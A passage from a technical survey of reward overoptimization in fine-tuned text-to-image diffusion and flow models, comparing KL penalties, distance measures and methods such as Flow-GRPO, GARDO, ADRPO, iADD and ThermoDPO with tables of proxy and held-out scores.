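Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a KL budget that grows in proportion to ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves possible gains unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. They construct a case in which the gain grows at the same rate as the bound, up to a constant factor. The bound levels off instead of falling, so it limits the benefit of extra KL but does not predict the amount of damage from it. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, their law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

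The budget K applies to finished outputs, so for an image generator it would limit the output KL. As the earlier example with 16,384 coordinates showed, a trajectory KL can reach thousands of nats even when each coordinate changes only slightly. Keeping the trajectory KL below 6.4 nats would satisfy the budget but might allow almost no tuning.

### What exists for image generators

No published study appears to have fitted a law like Gao and colleagues' to an image generator, using either a gold reward model or human ratings as the held-out score. Doing so would require many checkpoints, a trusted score for each, and a distance measure that is comparable across methods.

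Research on image generators usually doesn't plot reward against distance from the base model. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) compares how efficiently methods turn training samples into reward. The 2025 paper on the soft Q-function plots held-out scores against the proxy reward. When the proxy was the aesthetic score, ReFL and DRaFT scored high on it, but diversity and fit to the prompt dropped sharply. These plots show overoptimization without measuring distance, but Dai and colleagues' plot of per-prompt FID against reward includes it.

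*Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) plots the proxy reward against both distance and diversity. Its method, ADRPO, sets the penalty on distance separately for each image. The penalty's strength is 1 − A, where A is the image's reward minus the average for its prompt, limited to between −1 and 1. An image with a reward far above average gets no penalty, and one with a reward far below average gets twice the penalty of an average image.

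One experiment tuned Stable Diffusion 3 to raise the CLIP score and plotted checkpoints from each method's training run. ADRPO reached the highest reward for a given distance from the base model or a given level of diversity. DPO's reward levelled off early. ORW-CFM-W2, which uses a fixed penalty, gained reward but lost diversity.

The plots label the distance "W2 divergence". The training term with that name is the unweighted velocity gap, as it is in ORW-CFM-W2, so the plots presumably show this gap. ADRPO and ORW-CFM-W2 directly penalize this gap during training, while DPO does not, so the first two may look closer to the base model than they would under another distance measure.

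The final models also have held-out scores. RAFT, another method in the comparison, trains a model on its own highest-scoring images.

| Model | CLIP score (proxy) | CLIP diversity | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.27 | 5.08 | 5.53 | 0.97 |
| RAFT | 29.35 | 1.85 | 4.54 | 0.22 |
| DPO | 31.30 | 4.78 | 5.82 | 1.48 |
| ORW-CFM-W2 | 31.42 | 3.86 | 5.29 | 1.22 |
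| ADRPO | 32.97 | 5.13 | 6.27 | 1.61 |

DPO and ORW-CFM-W2 have almost the same proxy reward, but ORW-CFM-W2's images are less diverse and its aesthetic score is below the base model's. RAFT barely raised the proxy reward, but its images became much less diverse and scored worse on both held-out measures. ADRPO improved every score in the table, so its final model shows no sign of overoptimization on these measures. The frontiers plot only the proxy reward, so they cannot show whether a held-out score peaked earlier in training. The diversity measure uses CLIP, as the reward does.

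In *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024) plot FID against ImageReward for generators that make an image in two steps. Their method, LaSRO, trains a network to predict the reward from the latent, which provides a gradient even when the reward itself is not differentiable. They measured each method after every 1,000 updates up to 5,000, and LaSRO had the best combination of low FID and high ImageReward.

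FID in these plots measures distance to a fixed, human-selected reference collection from the MJHQ-30K benchmark, not to the base model's images. It therefore serves as a held-out score, and the plots contain no measure of drift from the base model.

Jia and colleagues also used FID to decide when to stop, reporting each method's ImageReward at the checkpoint with the lowest FID. LaSRO scored 0.998, the other methods 0.82 to 0.84, and the base model 0.781. Jia and colleagues caution that FID doesn't always agree with human judgement, and they also inspected images by eye when tuning the methods' settings.

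### Why the sampler changes the horizontal axis

A curve plotted against trajectory KL depends on the sampler as well as the model. For the same velocity gap, the flow sampler described earlier gives about 32 times as much KL at noise level 0.1 as at 0.7. Suppose a model's held-out score peaks at a trajectory KL of 7.4, measured at noise level 0.7. If the velocity gaps stay the same, measuring the same checkpoints at noise level 0.1 would put the peak at about 236. Stopping at a KL of 50 would therefore end training long after the peak if KL is measured at noise level 0.7, but long before it if KL is measured at 0.1.

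A curve can fit Gao and colleagues' formula well despite this problem. If the KL is 32 times as large, d is 5.65 times as large, and the stretched curve still fits the reinforcement-learning formula exactly. Only the constants change, from α = 1 and β = 0.5 to about α = 0.33 and β = 0.09. Constants fitted with different samplers are therefore not comparable.

With a deterministic sampler, the trajectory KL is infinite, so a developer cannot plot reward against it. Two-step generators like those in Jia and colleagues' experiments have this problem in their second step, which adds no noise. ADRPO also generates images deterministically, so a velocity gap is a better measure of distance for it than a trajectory KL.

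A developer comparing methods can evaluate every checkpoint with one stochastic sampler, using the same noise level, number of steps and guidance weight. This puts the trajectory KLs on one scale, but the comparison is informative only if every model works well with that sampler. Even then, differences in the sampling paths can inflate the KL. A distance between sets of images avoids both problems.

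### Matching by reward, distance or training steps

To rank two methods, a researcher has to decide which checkpoints to compare. The choice can reverse the result, as in this invented example:

| Method | Training steps | Distance | Proxy reward | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| A | 200 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| B | 200 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

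After 200 steps, A has a higher held-out score than B (0.55 against 0.50). At a distance of 20 from the base model, B scores higher (0.50 against 0.45). At a proxy reward of 0.8, A again scores higher, but it has moved twice as far from the base model as B.

Small changes in the set-up can reverse these results too. If A trained with half the learning rate and needed twice as many steps to reach each point, B would lead after 200 steps, although A's curve against distance would be unchanged. If the distances are trajectory KLs and A's sampler doubled them, A's corrected distances would be 10 and 20, and A would lead at a distance of 20.

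In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needs more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, so it looks less efficient at equal KL. The two methods look much more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy reward. Best-of-n has the higher gold score at first, but reinforcement learning later reaches a higher peak. Even a comparison at equal proxy reward can therefore favour either method, depending on the reward level chosen.

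In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) report a similar reversal for image generators. They tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on CLIP score and measured diversity with the Inception Score, which is high when the Inception network classifies each image confidently and the images together span many categories. Their method, iADD, trains on a few denoising steps at first and gradually adds more. During image generation, it drops unpromising partial images and branches from promising ones. They compared it with DanceGRPO and BranchGRPO at matched checkpoints and computed the area under each method's curve of reward against diversity.

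| Method | CLIP score | Inception Score | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 0.3886 | 1.2750 | 39.3% |
| BranchGRPO | 0.3854 | 1.2917 | 43.7% |
| iADD | 0.3830 | 1.3035 | 83.7% |

The order by reward is the reverse of the order by area. The rewards differ by less than 2%, so a few more training steps might have changed their order. The areas are calculated from the whole curve and differ by a factor of two. These curves measure diversity instead of distance from the base model, but the choice of checkpoints matters in the same way.

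For each method in their main comparison, Neupane and colleagues chose the checkpoint closest to an ideal combination of reward and Inception Score. This avoids penalising a method for training too long, but the choice depends on how the two scores are scaled.

Comparing methods at equal training steps suits questions about compute, if each step takes a similar amount. Comparing them at equal distance shows how much each method gained from the same amount of drift, and requires a distance measure that treats all the methods alike. Comparing them at equal reward, as Passaro and colleagues did, shows how far each method moved from the base model to reach a given score. But one of the models may have reached that score by exploiting a flaw in the reward, as in Black and colleagues' counting experiment, so this comparison also needs a held-out score.

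## Does holding the distance down prevent reward hacking?

If distance from the base model tracks reward hacking, penalising that distance should reduce hacking without lowering the proxy reward. Models trained with and without the penalty have to be compared at equal reward, because the penalty also slows training. In published experiments, penalised models usually have better held-out scores, but researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents hacking or only delays it.

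Fan and colleagues added the KL bound to their training objective in 2023 because they feared that a model tuned on reward alone would overfit to the reward and lose some of the base model's skill. They also added KL penalties to supervised tuning, where an earlier method had produced over-saturated images, and reported that the penalties could reduce such failures. Their penalised reinforcement learning generally beat supervised tuning on both prompt fit and image quality, but comparing these two training methods doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

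### Flow-GRPO with and without a penalty

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, each with and without a KL penalty. They set the penalty's strength to 0.004 for GenEval and text rendering and 0.001 for PickScore, to keep the divergence small and nearly constant during training. They computed the held-out scores on DrawBench prompts. One of these scores, DeQA, responds to distortion, damaged texture and other low-level flaws.

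| Training reward | Penalty | Proxy reward (base model's) | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 (0.63) | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 (0.63) | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.93 (0.59) | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
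| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.92 (0.59) | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 (21.72) | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | – | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 (21.72) | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | – | 3.66 |

On GenEval, the penalty did not lower the reward. DeQA fell by 0.06 points with the penalty and by 1.30 without it. ImageReward rose above the base model's with the penalty and halved without it. Text rendering shows the same pattern with smaller differences.

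In the PickScore results, by contrast, every held-out score rose without a penalty, and the aesthetic score was higher than with one. But each score is calculated from a single image, so the scores did not reflect the collapse described earlier, in which different seeds gave nearly identical pictures. The penalty prevented this collapse. Liu and colleagues show the collapse with sample images and do not report a diversity score.

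The tuned GenEval model also improved on tasks it had not trained on. Its score on prompts with unfamiliar types of object rose from 0.64 to 0.90. After training on counts of two to four, its accuracy on five or six objects rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Much of what it learned therefore applied beyond the training prompts, although a detector-based score could have the same flaws on the new prompts.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty lengthens training and that reward hacking still occurs on some prompts. They also do not report how far each finished model was from the base model, so the experiment shows that adding the penalty improved the images, but not how the damage varied with distance.

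### Is the penalty just a slow form of early stopping?

A developer could instead train without a penalty and keep a checkpoint from before the images deteriorated. Liu and colleagues argue that this is not equivalent to training with a penalty, because the penalised model eventually reaches the same reward with better images.

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), however, concluded in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* that a KL penalty mainly changes how long reward hacking takes to appear. The penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but models trained with and without it showed similar hacking once their rewards were comparable. When GenEval was the reward, images typically had missing or simplified backgrounds and repeated structures. With human-preference rewards, they collapsed into recurring styles and colours.

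There is a theoretical case for their view. As described earlier, the best trade-off between reward and output KL for a given prompt has the form

P_s(x) ∝ Q(x) · exp( s·r(x) )

where Q is the base model and s is 1/β for a penalty of strength β. Idealised training against a moving reference passes through the same family of distributions, with s increasing each round. The average reward rises with s, at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under P_s. Two models in this family with the same average reward must therefore have the same distribution of images, whether the developer used a penalty or stopped early.

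Real training can leave this family. For any model P with the same average reward as P_s,

KL(P‖Q) = KL(P‖P_s) + KL(P_s‖Q)

The last term is the smallest distance at which that reward is possible. The term before it is extra drift, which a penalty can remove without reducing the reward.

Suppose 60% of the base model's images for a prompt pass a detector's check, and 90% are sharp, whether or not they pass. Raising the pass rate to 95% requires a KL from the base model of at least 0.33. A model that reaches 95% but makes only half its images sharp has a KL of 0.84. A KL penalty favours the sharper model, because blurring the images increases the KL without increasing the reward.

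The penalty works less well against a change that earns reward. Suppose half of the base model's images have plain backgrounds, and these pass 80% of the time, compared with 40% for busy ones. Among models with a 95% pass rate, the one with the smallest KL from the base model produces plain backgrounds in 65% of its images, even though nobody asked for them. Holding the distance down cannot reduce this share without lowering the pass rate or adding some other drift.

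This may partly explain the disagreement. The distortions that DeQA measures probably add little to an object detector's score, so a penalty can remove them with little loss of reward. Plain backgrounds may raise the score, which would make them harder to remove. Neither paper tests this explanation. In the example, even a model that passed every time would have plain backgrounds in only two thirds of its images. The severe loss of backgrounds that Liang and colleagues describe therefore suggests that real training also adds drift the reward does not require.

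The experiments also differ in several ways:

| | Liu and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Compares 24 images for each prompt | Uses a second network to predict the reward at each step |
| GenEval reward | Gives partial credit | 1 if every check passes, otherwise 0 |
| Base model's GenEval score | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Penalty strength | 0.004 for GenEval | Not stated |
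| Evidence of hacking | Automatic scores and sample images | Described in words |

The difference in base scores is largely due to guidance, which Liang and colleagues turned off in all their experiments. If they also measured the penalty against the unguided base model, the penalty pulled the tuned model towards much weaker images than it did in Liu and colleagues' set-up. A very weak penalty could also have slowed training slightly without changing the final result. Liang and colleagues give no held-out scores for the penalised runs, so it is hard to judge how similar the hacking was.

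Flow-GRPO's comparison also has a weakness. GenEval scores cannot exceed 1, so a model can stay near 0.95 while continuing to change. Flow-GRPO does not report when each model in the table was saved, and its learning curves show only the proxy reward. The unpenalised model may have kept moving away from the base model long after it first reached 0.95.

Two models tuned without a penalty can reach the same proxy reward with very different amounts of damage. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) tuned the same generator as Liu and colleagues on GenEval without a penalty and also reached 0.95. ImageReward fell from 0.83 to 0.73 in their run, compared with a fall from 0.87 to 0.44 in Liu and colleagues'.

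He and colleagues also made a comparison closer to the one needed to settle the dispute. They trained with DiffusionNFT, once without a penalty and once with a penalty of strength 0.04, and evaluated the penalised model twice. HPSv3 is a later version of the Human Preference Score. Diversity is the average distance between DINOv3 features of images generated for the same prompt.

| Penalty and training steps | GenEval (proxy) | HPSv3 | PickScore | Aesthetic score | Diversity |
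|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 5.07 | 21.84 |
| No penalty, 400 steps | 0.94 | 5.66 | 21.85 | 4.23 | 11.78 |
| Penalty, 400 steps | 0.72 | 11.51 | 22.54 | 4.87 | 13.87 |
| Penalty, 1,200 steps | 0.90 | 10.04 | 21.96 | 4.55 | 13.70 |

At 400 steps, the penalised model has much better held-out scores than the unpenalised one but also a much lower reward. The penalised model at 1,200 steps is a fairer comparison. Its HPSv3 score is far higher than the unpenalised model's and also above the base model's, which supports Liu and colleagues. But between 400 and 1,200 steps, every held-out score fell as the reward rose, as Liang and colleagues would expect, and PickScore ended only 0.11 above the unpenalised model's. The penalty also did little to preserve diversity, which was already more than a third below the base model's at 400 steps.

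The remaining gap in reward, 0.90 against 0.94, could explain some, but probably not all, of the 4.4-point difference in quality as measured by HPSv3. On this evidence, a penalty can do more than early stopping, but continued training can still remove much of the benefit.

Liang and colleagues added other rewards to reduce the hacking. Training on HPS alongside GenEval gave richer scenes and delayed the hacking, but the model could still come to rely on shortcuts if trained long enough, so they still recommend early stopping.

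### Better trade-offs without a penalty in iADD

Neupane and colleagues tested KL penalties by comparing diversity at a fixed CLIP score of 0.38, and CLIP score at a fixed diversity of 1.285. They call their diversity measure the Inception Score but compute it from CLIP embeddings instead of the Inception network, so it is not fully independent of the reward.

| Method with a KL penalty | CLIP score at fixed diversity | Diversity at fixed CLIP score |
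|---|---|---|
| DPOK | 0.3582 | 1.2855 |
| B²-DiffuRL | 0.3646 | 1.2784 |
| iADD | 0.3800 | 1.3002 |

All three methods have a penalty, so the differences between them come from other parts of the training. B²-DiffuRL concentrates its updates on the late denoising steps. iADD's gradual schedule spreads them across all the steps and limits how much of the model's behaviour can change early in training.

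The unpenalised iADD model in the earlier comparison did slightly better than this on both scores (0.3830 and 1.3035), though Neupane and colleagues did not choose that checkpoint at a fixed reward or diversity. The result still shows that a model can balance reward and diversity well without a KL penalty. Neupane and colleagues write that the penalty made iADD more robust against reward hacking, but they do not report a separate measure of hacking for this comparison.

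### What a uniform penalty holds back

A penalty on distance from the base model applies to wanted changes as well as unwanted ones. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues call this reference mismatch in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024). If people prefer features that the base model seldom produces, producing them more often increases the distance, so the penalty limits the improvement.

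The formula for the best trade-off shows how strong this resistance can be. He and colleagues divide the formula for one image by that for another:

P(x₁)/P(x₂) = Q(x₁)/Q(x₂) · exp( (r(x₁) − r(x₂))/β )

If the base model makes image x₁ a thousand times less often than image x₂, the tuned model makes both equally often only when the reward for x₁ is higher by β·ln 1,000, or about 6.9β. With a strong penalty (a large β), an excellent but unusual image can therefore remain rare.

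Researchers tested the effect on counting. They tuned each model for 2,000 steps on prompts for one to nine objects, then asked it for ten or eleven, which the base model almost never got right.

| Method | Accuracy on the training task | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, penalty 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
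| GRPO, no penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The stronger penalty held back the skill that training was meant to teach. The weaker one reduced accuracy on the training task but barely affected the larger counts. These comparisons use the same number of training steps, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

Jena and colleagues also found that the right penalty strength depends on the generator. They tuned two models by passing gradients from the reward back through the denoising steps. The larger one, SDXL, made high-quality images at a strength of 10, while Stable Diffusion v1.4 broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1. A penalty strength reported for one generator is therefore a poor guide to how tightly it would restrain another. Each setting required a separate training run of 32 GPU hours.

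They also object that the penalty covers every denoising step. Because the early steps settle the composition, they recommend restraining those steps more. The trajectory KL for flow models restrains them less than the later steps. But stronger restraint early on also has a drawback, since the first half of the steps produced most of the gain in reward in Meral and colleagues' experiments.

Jena and colleagues' solution, Annealed Importance Guidance, changes how the tuned model generates images but not the model itself. Generation starts mostly with the base model's predictions and gradually shifts to the tuned model's, at a rate the user can choose. In Neupane and colleagues' comparison, this method kept diversity higher (1.3147) than any of the training methods did, but it had the lowest CLIP score (0.3526). With this method, the distance from the base model depends on the mixing schedule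 as well as the tuned weights, so a developer has to measure it on images generated with the schedule that users will get.

Developers can adjust the distance after training more simply by shrinking the change in the weights. Many methods store this change separately as a low-rank update (LoRA), which the developer can multiply by a number between 0 and 1. Jena and colleagues show that, if the training loss is roughly bowl-shaped near its minimum, this has the same effect as a quadratic penalty on the weights. A penalty of strength α corresponds to a multiplier of 1/(1 + α), so α = 1 halves the update. Scaling the update requires no further training, but it shrinks wanted and unwanted changes alike.

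Jena and colleagues also propose a spectral distance that compares only how widely two sets of images spread. It ignores any overall shift between them, to avoid counting reference mismatch as damage. This suits a study of lost diversity, but it could miss some reward hacking. A model that gave every image the same artifact while keeping their variety could have a spectral distance near zero.

### Penalising only the suspicious images

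GARDO applies the penalty to images whose proxy reward looks unreliable. It calculates each image's uncertainty as the share of the batch that the image beats on the proxy reward, minus the average share it beats on the aesthetic score and ImageReward. If the proxy reward is text accuracy, an image that beats 95% of the batch on it, but only 20% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward, has an uncertainty of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. At the start of training, the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty receive the penalty. That share grows or shrinks by a tenth when the average uncertainty leaves its recent range.

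GARDO also replaces the reference with a copy of the current model whenever the KL exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 gradient steps if it does not. A third component gives more weight to above-average images whose DINOv3 features differ from those of other images for the same prompt.

The table shows the GenEval results after 2,000 steps. It omits the aesthetic score and ImageReward because GARDO uses them to choose which images to penalise, so they are not independent checks.

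| Method | GenEval (proxy) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, uniform penalty 0.01 | 0.81 | 22.5 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity component | 0.95 | 22.1 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO recovered most of the HPSv3 score that the unpenalised model lost at the same reward, though it remained below the base model. Its diversity score was higher than the base model's, but training had rewarded differences in the same DINOv3 features that the score uses, so the version without the diversity component gives a fairer estimate of what the selective penalty and the resets preserved.

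These results do not show that the improvement came from choosing the right images, because the average penalty was also lower. A penalty of 0.04 on 10% of the images averages 0.004 over the batch, which is less than half the uniform penalty in the table and equal to the uniform penalty with which Liu and colleagues reached 0.95. He and colleagues did not report a run with a uniform penalty of 0.004, or one that penalised a random 10% of images.

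The uniform-penalty run also did not divide the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, a step the unpenalised run included. When nearly all the images in a group score alike, this division turns tiny, often meaningless differences into large training signals. Removing it from the unpenalised run raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91, so the step explains little of the difference between the two runs.

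As with any moving reference, the KL that GARDO records during training is not a useful warning sign. The reference changes about 20 times or more in a 2,000-step run, so the KL can stay near 0.0001 no matter how far the model has moved in total. GARDO is designed to allow even a large distance from the original base model, provided the other scorers agree with the proxy.

### Reversing the order of the KL

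Most of these penalties approximate KL(P‖Q), averaged over the tuned model's images. The supervised method of Fan and colleagues uses the opposite order, KL(Q‖P). It trains on the base model's images and weights each one by its reward. Adding a constant γ to every weight introduces the penalty, because the extra term trains the tuned model to give high probability to everything the base model makes.

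Suppose two images have rewards of 1 and 0.2. Without the constant γ, the first image counts five times as much as the second in training. With γ = 1, it counts 1.67 times as much, and with γ = 9, 1.09 times. As γ grows, training approaches ordinary retraining on the base model's own output.

The two orders of the KL divergence detect different failures. In the photograph-and-drawing example, a tuned model that makes only drawings has a KL(P‖Q) of 0.69 but an infinite KL(Q‖P). If instead 10% of the tuned model's images are a kind of noise that the base model never produces, and the rest follow the base model's distribution, KL(P‖Q) is infinite and KL(Q‖P) is only 0.11. A low KL(Q‖P) is therefore good evidence that the tuned model has kept the base model's variety, but KL(Q‖P) can be low even when one in ten images has a new artifact.

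## When distance means reward hacking and when it means improvement

The reasoning behind distance as a sign of reward hacking has two premises and a conclusion:

- The proxy reward is reliable on images like the base model's.
- A large distance means that the tuned model's images are no longer like the base model's.
- Reward gained at a large distance is therefore suspect.

Both premises are partly true, and the conclusion leaves room for large changes that people want.

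### Is the proxy reliable near the base model?

The main reason to think that distance from the base model signals reward hacking comes from He and colleagues. Reward models such as ImageReward are trained on a finite set of rated images and are accurate only on similar ones. Tuning can quickly lead the generator to produce images unlike those. It also reinforces an image whose score is wrongly high just as strongly as one that deserves its score, so errors that inflate the score accumulate.

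Where a learned reward is accurate depends on its training images, which may not resemble the base model's. PickScore dates from 2023, so even the ordinary output of a newer generator may differ from the images it was trained on. A rule-based reward such as text-reading accuracy depends only on the lettering, so a smeared background doesn't lower the score, however near or far the model is from the base model.

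Hong and colleagues' pairs of clean and flawed images show that rewards can be unreliable on ordinary generated pictures. The worst of the eight existing scorers, an image-quality model called MANIQA, scored the clean image higher in only 39% of pairs. For the prompt "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair", HPS gave the flawed image 0.336 and the clean one 0.329, while the object detector gave both 0.4.

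A weaker premise survives this objection. Define the proxy's error on an image as its score minus the image's true quality, measured on the same scale. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the square-root limit in Aouad and colleagues' KL budget holds for any reward whose values on the base model's outputs have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The same mathematics applies to the error:

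rise in average error ≤ σ·√(2·output KL)

where σ describes the spread of the errors. If σ is 1 point, an output KL of 0.02 nats allows the average error to rise by at most 0.2 points, and an output KL of 2 nats allows 2 points. A model that stays very close to the base model therefore can't gain much false reward, even from a poor proxy. It can't gain much true quality either, because quality obeys the same kind of limit.

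The bound fails if the proxy gives a few rare images wildly wrong scores. It uses the output KL. The trajectory KL is at least as large, so substituting it also gives a valid limit, but usually one too loose to be useful.

### Does a large distance mean unfamiliar images?

KL and set distances compare whole distributions, but how reliable a proxy is depends on the individual images. Suppose the base model draws a correct image for some prompt 1% of the time, and the tuned model draws only those images, in the same relative proportions. The output KL is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, even though the base model could have made every image. If instead 1% of the tuned model's images show something the base model would never draw, a set distance may barely change.

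Rare images are riskier, which is a good reason for caution. The reward model's training data probably contained few of them, and the highest-scoring 1% of any collection includes a disproportionate share of images that the reward model overrates. The size of the risk depends on how rare the images were and how noisy the reward model is, and distance from the base model doesn't measure either.

Whether distance indicates reward hacking or improvement also depends on how it is measured. A trajectory KL can grow while the images stay the same, and a distance that responds mainly to layout can miss reward hacking in fine texture.

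### Manifold drift

In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) picture the base model's possible images as a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible arrays. Tuning can change how common different images on the surface are, or it can push images off it. They call the second effect manifold drift and regard it as a root cause of reward hacking.

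Their main theorem concerns how a single training update moves the image produced from one particular noise array. This movement has a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it. If the right-angle part is not zero to first order, the image leaves the surface for every sufficiently small step size.

For small enough steps, the curve of the surface can't account for the part of an update at right angles to it. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a point that moves 0.1 along the circle ends up about 0.005 below the tangent line at its starting point, and a point that moves 0.01 ends up only about 0.00005 below. This gap shrinks with the square of the distance moved, while the right-angle part of an update shrinks only in proportion to the step size.

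The theorem holds for any training objective, and an update to a large network would rarely move an image exactly along the surface, so beneficial training would usually move images off it too. The theorem doesn't determine how far the images move or whether they get worse. The surface is also an idealisation. A flow model with a smooth velocity field spreads Gaussian noise over the whole space, however thinly, so no image is strictly impossible and any practical test needs a tolerance.

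Han and colleagues' main example is FlowDPO, which adapts DPO to flow models. For each pair of images, it trains the network to predict velocities more accurately than the base model on the preferred image and less accurately on the rejected one. They argue that pushing predictions away from the rejected image can also push the output off the surface.

Their remedy, ThermoDPO, adds an anchor. Let Δ_w and Δ_l be the tuned network's squared errors on the preferred and rejected images, minus the base model's errors on the same images, and let ℓ_w be the tuned network's own error on the preferred image. The loss for one pair at time t is

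τ·t²·ln( 1 + exp((Δ_w − Δ_l)/τ) + exp(ℓ_w/τ) )

Without the last term, this would be a rescaled FlowDPO loss. The last term, the anchor, penalises the network for failing to reconstruct the preferred image. As the temperature τ approaches zero, the larger of the two terms dominates. Where the anchor is larger, the model simply learns to reproduce preferred images, as in rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which trains on preferred images alone. The experiments omit the factor t², which would switch the anchor off near the end of generation.

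The first experiment used points in three dimensions instead of images. The base model generated points on a surface with two bumps, the preferred regions, and a dip, the region to avoid. A point counted as on the surface if its height was within 0.15 of the correct value. In FlowDPO, a larger β means a stronger pull towards the base model.

| Method | In a preferred region | On the surface | Both |
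|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO, β = 1 | 92.0% | 0% | 0% |
| FlowDPO, β = 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% | 37.7% |
| FlowDPO, β = 1, with a KL penalty | 51.7% | 87.4% | 45.7% |
| RFT | 93.6% | 88.3% | 83.4% |
| ThermoDPO, β = 1 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 87.6% |

Three methods put more than 90% of their points in the preferred regions. FlowDPO did so by moving points off the surface entirely, while RFT and ThermoDPO mostly moved them along it. The success rate does not reflect this difference. The KL penalty kept most points on the surface but lost much of the gain.

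Han and colleagues then tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs chosen for legible text. The table shows results at a guidance weight of 4.5.

| Model | Text accuracy (proxy) | GenEval | HPSv3 | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
| FlowDPO with a KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 | 3.09 |
| RFT | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |
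| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |

FlowDPO worsened every held-out score, while ThermoDPO improved all of them. RFT had the best held-out scores but a much smaller gain in text accuracy. In comparisons on 30 prompts, people generally preferred ThermoDPO's images for visual quality. These results don't include distance from the base model, so they can't show whether FlowDPO's scores worsened because it left the base model's range.

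Han and colleagues concede that leaving that range can help when the base model is weak. Their objection is partly theoretical. DPO is derived from a KL-penalized objective, whose best solution gives zero probability to any image the base model never makes. Manifold drift is therefore inconsistent with the objective, but people might still like the resulting images.

Fan and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They expect reinforcement learning to achieve higher rewards than supervised tuning because it can produce images outside the base model's range, while supervised tuning only imitates images inside it. In their experiments, training only on the base model's own output was not enough to preserve quality, and the supervised model often produced over-saturated images.

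### When a study defines hacking as drift

The summary score in Han and colleagues' three-dimensional experiment averages the share of points on the surface and the share both on the surface and in a preferred region. A method that leaves the surface can't score well, so the score can't show whether leaving it does harm. This is acceptable in a constructed example, where the researchers decide what counts as a good point.

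The problem is more serious for images. Han and colleagues suggest that tuning on PickScore may also cause manifold drift, which people hardly notice because the pictures still look good. If such drift counts as reward hacking, then drift indicates hacking by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

Passaro and colleagues also treat drift as undesirable, and rank models with the same reward higher if they drifted less. This is reasonable for a developer who wants to keep the base model's variety and style, but lower drift at equal reward is not in itself evidence of less reward hacking.

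Other definitions of hacking are not circular, so they leave its link with distance open to testing. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* counts a model as hacking only if people judge its images to be worse. He et al. call a proxy hackable if a model that maximises it can have a lower true reward than the base model. Their definition is lenient, since a model that improved and then lost half its gain would still beat the base model.

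### "Four roses"

Fan and colleagues describe a large change that most users would want. Stable Diffusion v1.5 tended to produce whiskey-related pictures for the prompt "Four roses", which is also the name of a whiskey brand. After they tuned the model on this prompt with ImageReward, it produced flowers, and the average ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

They did not report a distance for this experiment, but any measure sensitive to a picture's subject would probably have been large. The higher score alone would be weak evidence of improvement, because training maximised that score. The pictures are better evidence, since anyone can see whether they show roses.

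"Like the base model's images" can mean like its images for the same prompt or like its images for all prompts. In this case, flowers were unusual for the prompt, but the base model could presumably draw roses if a different prompt asked for them. A per-prompt distance would therefore be large, while the individual pictures might look ordinary among the base model's images for all prompts.

### The least distance an improvement requires

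Any improvement requires some distance, and for a pass-or-fail reward the minimum is easy to calculate. Sort the images for a prompt into those that pass and those that fail. If tuning raises the pass rate from p to q, the data processing inequality gives

output KL ≥ q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

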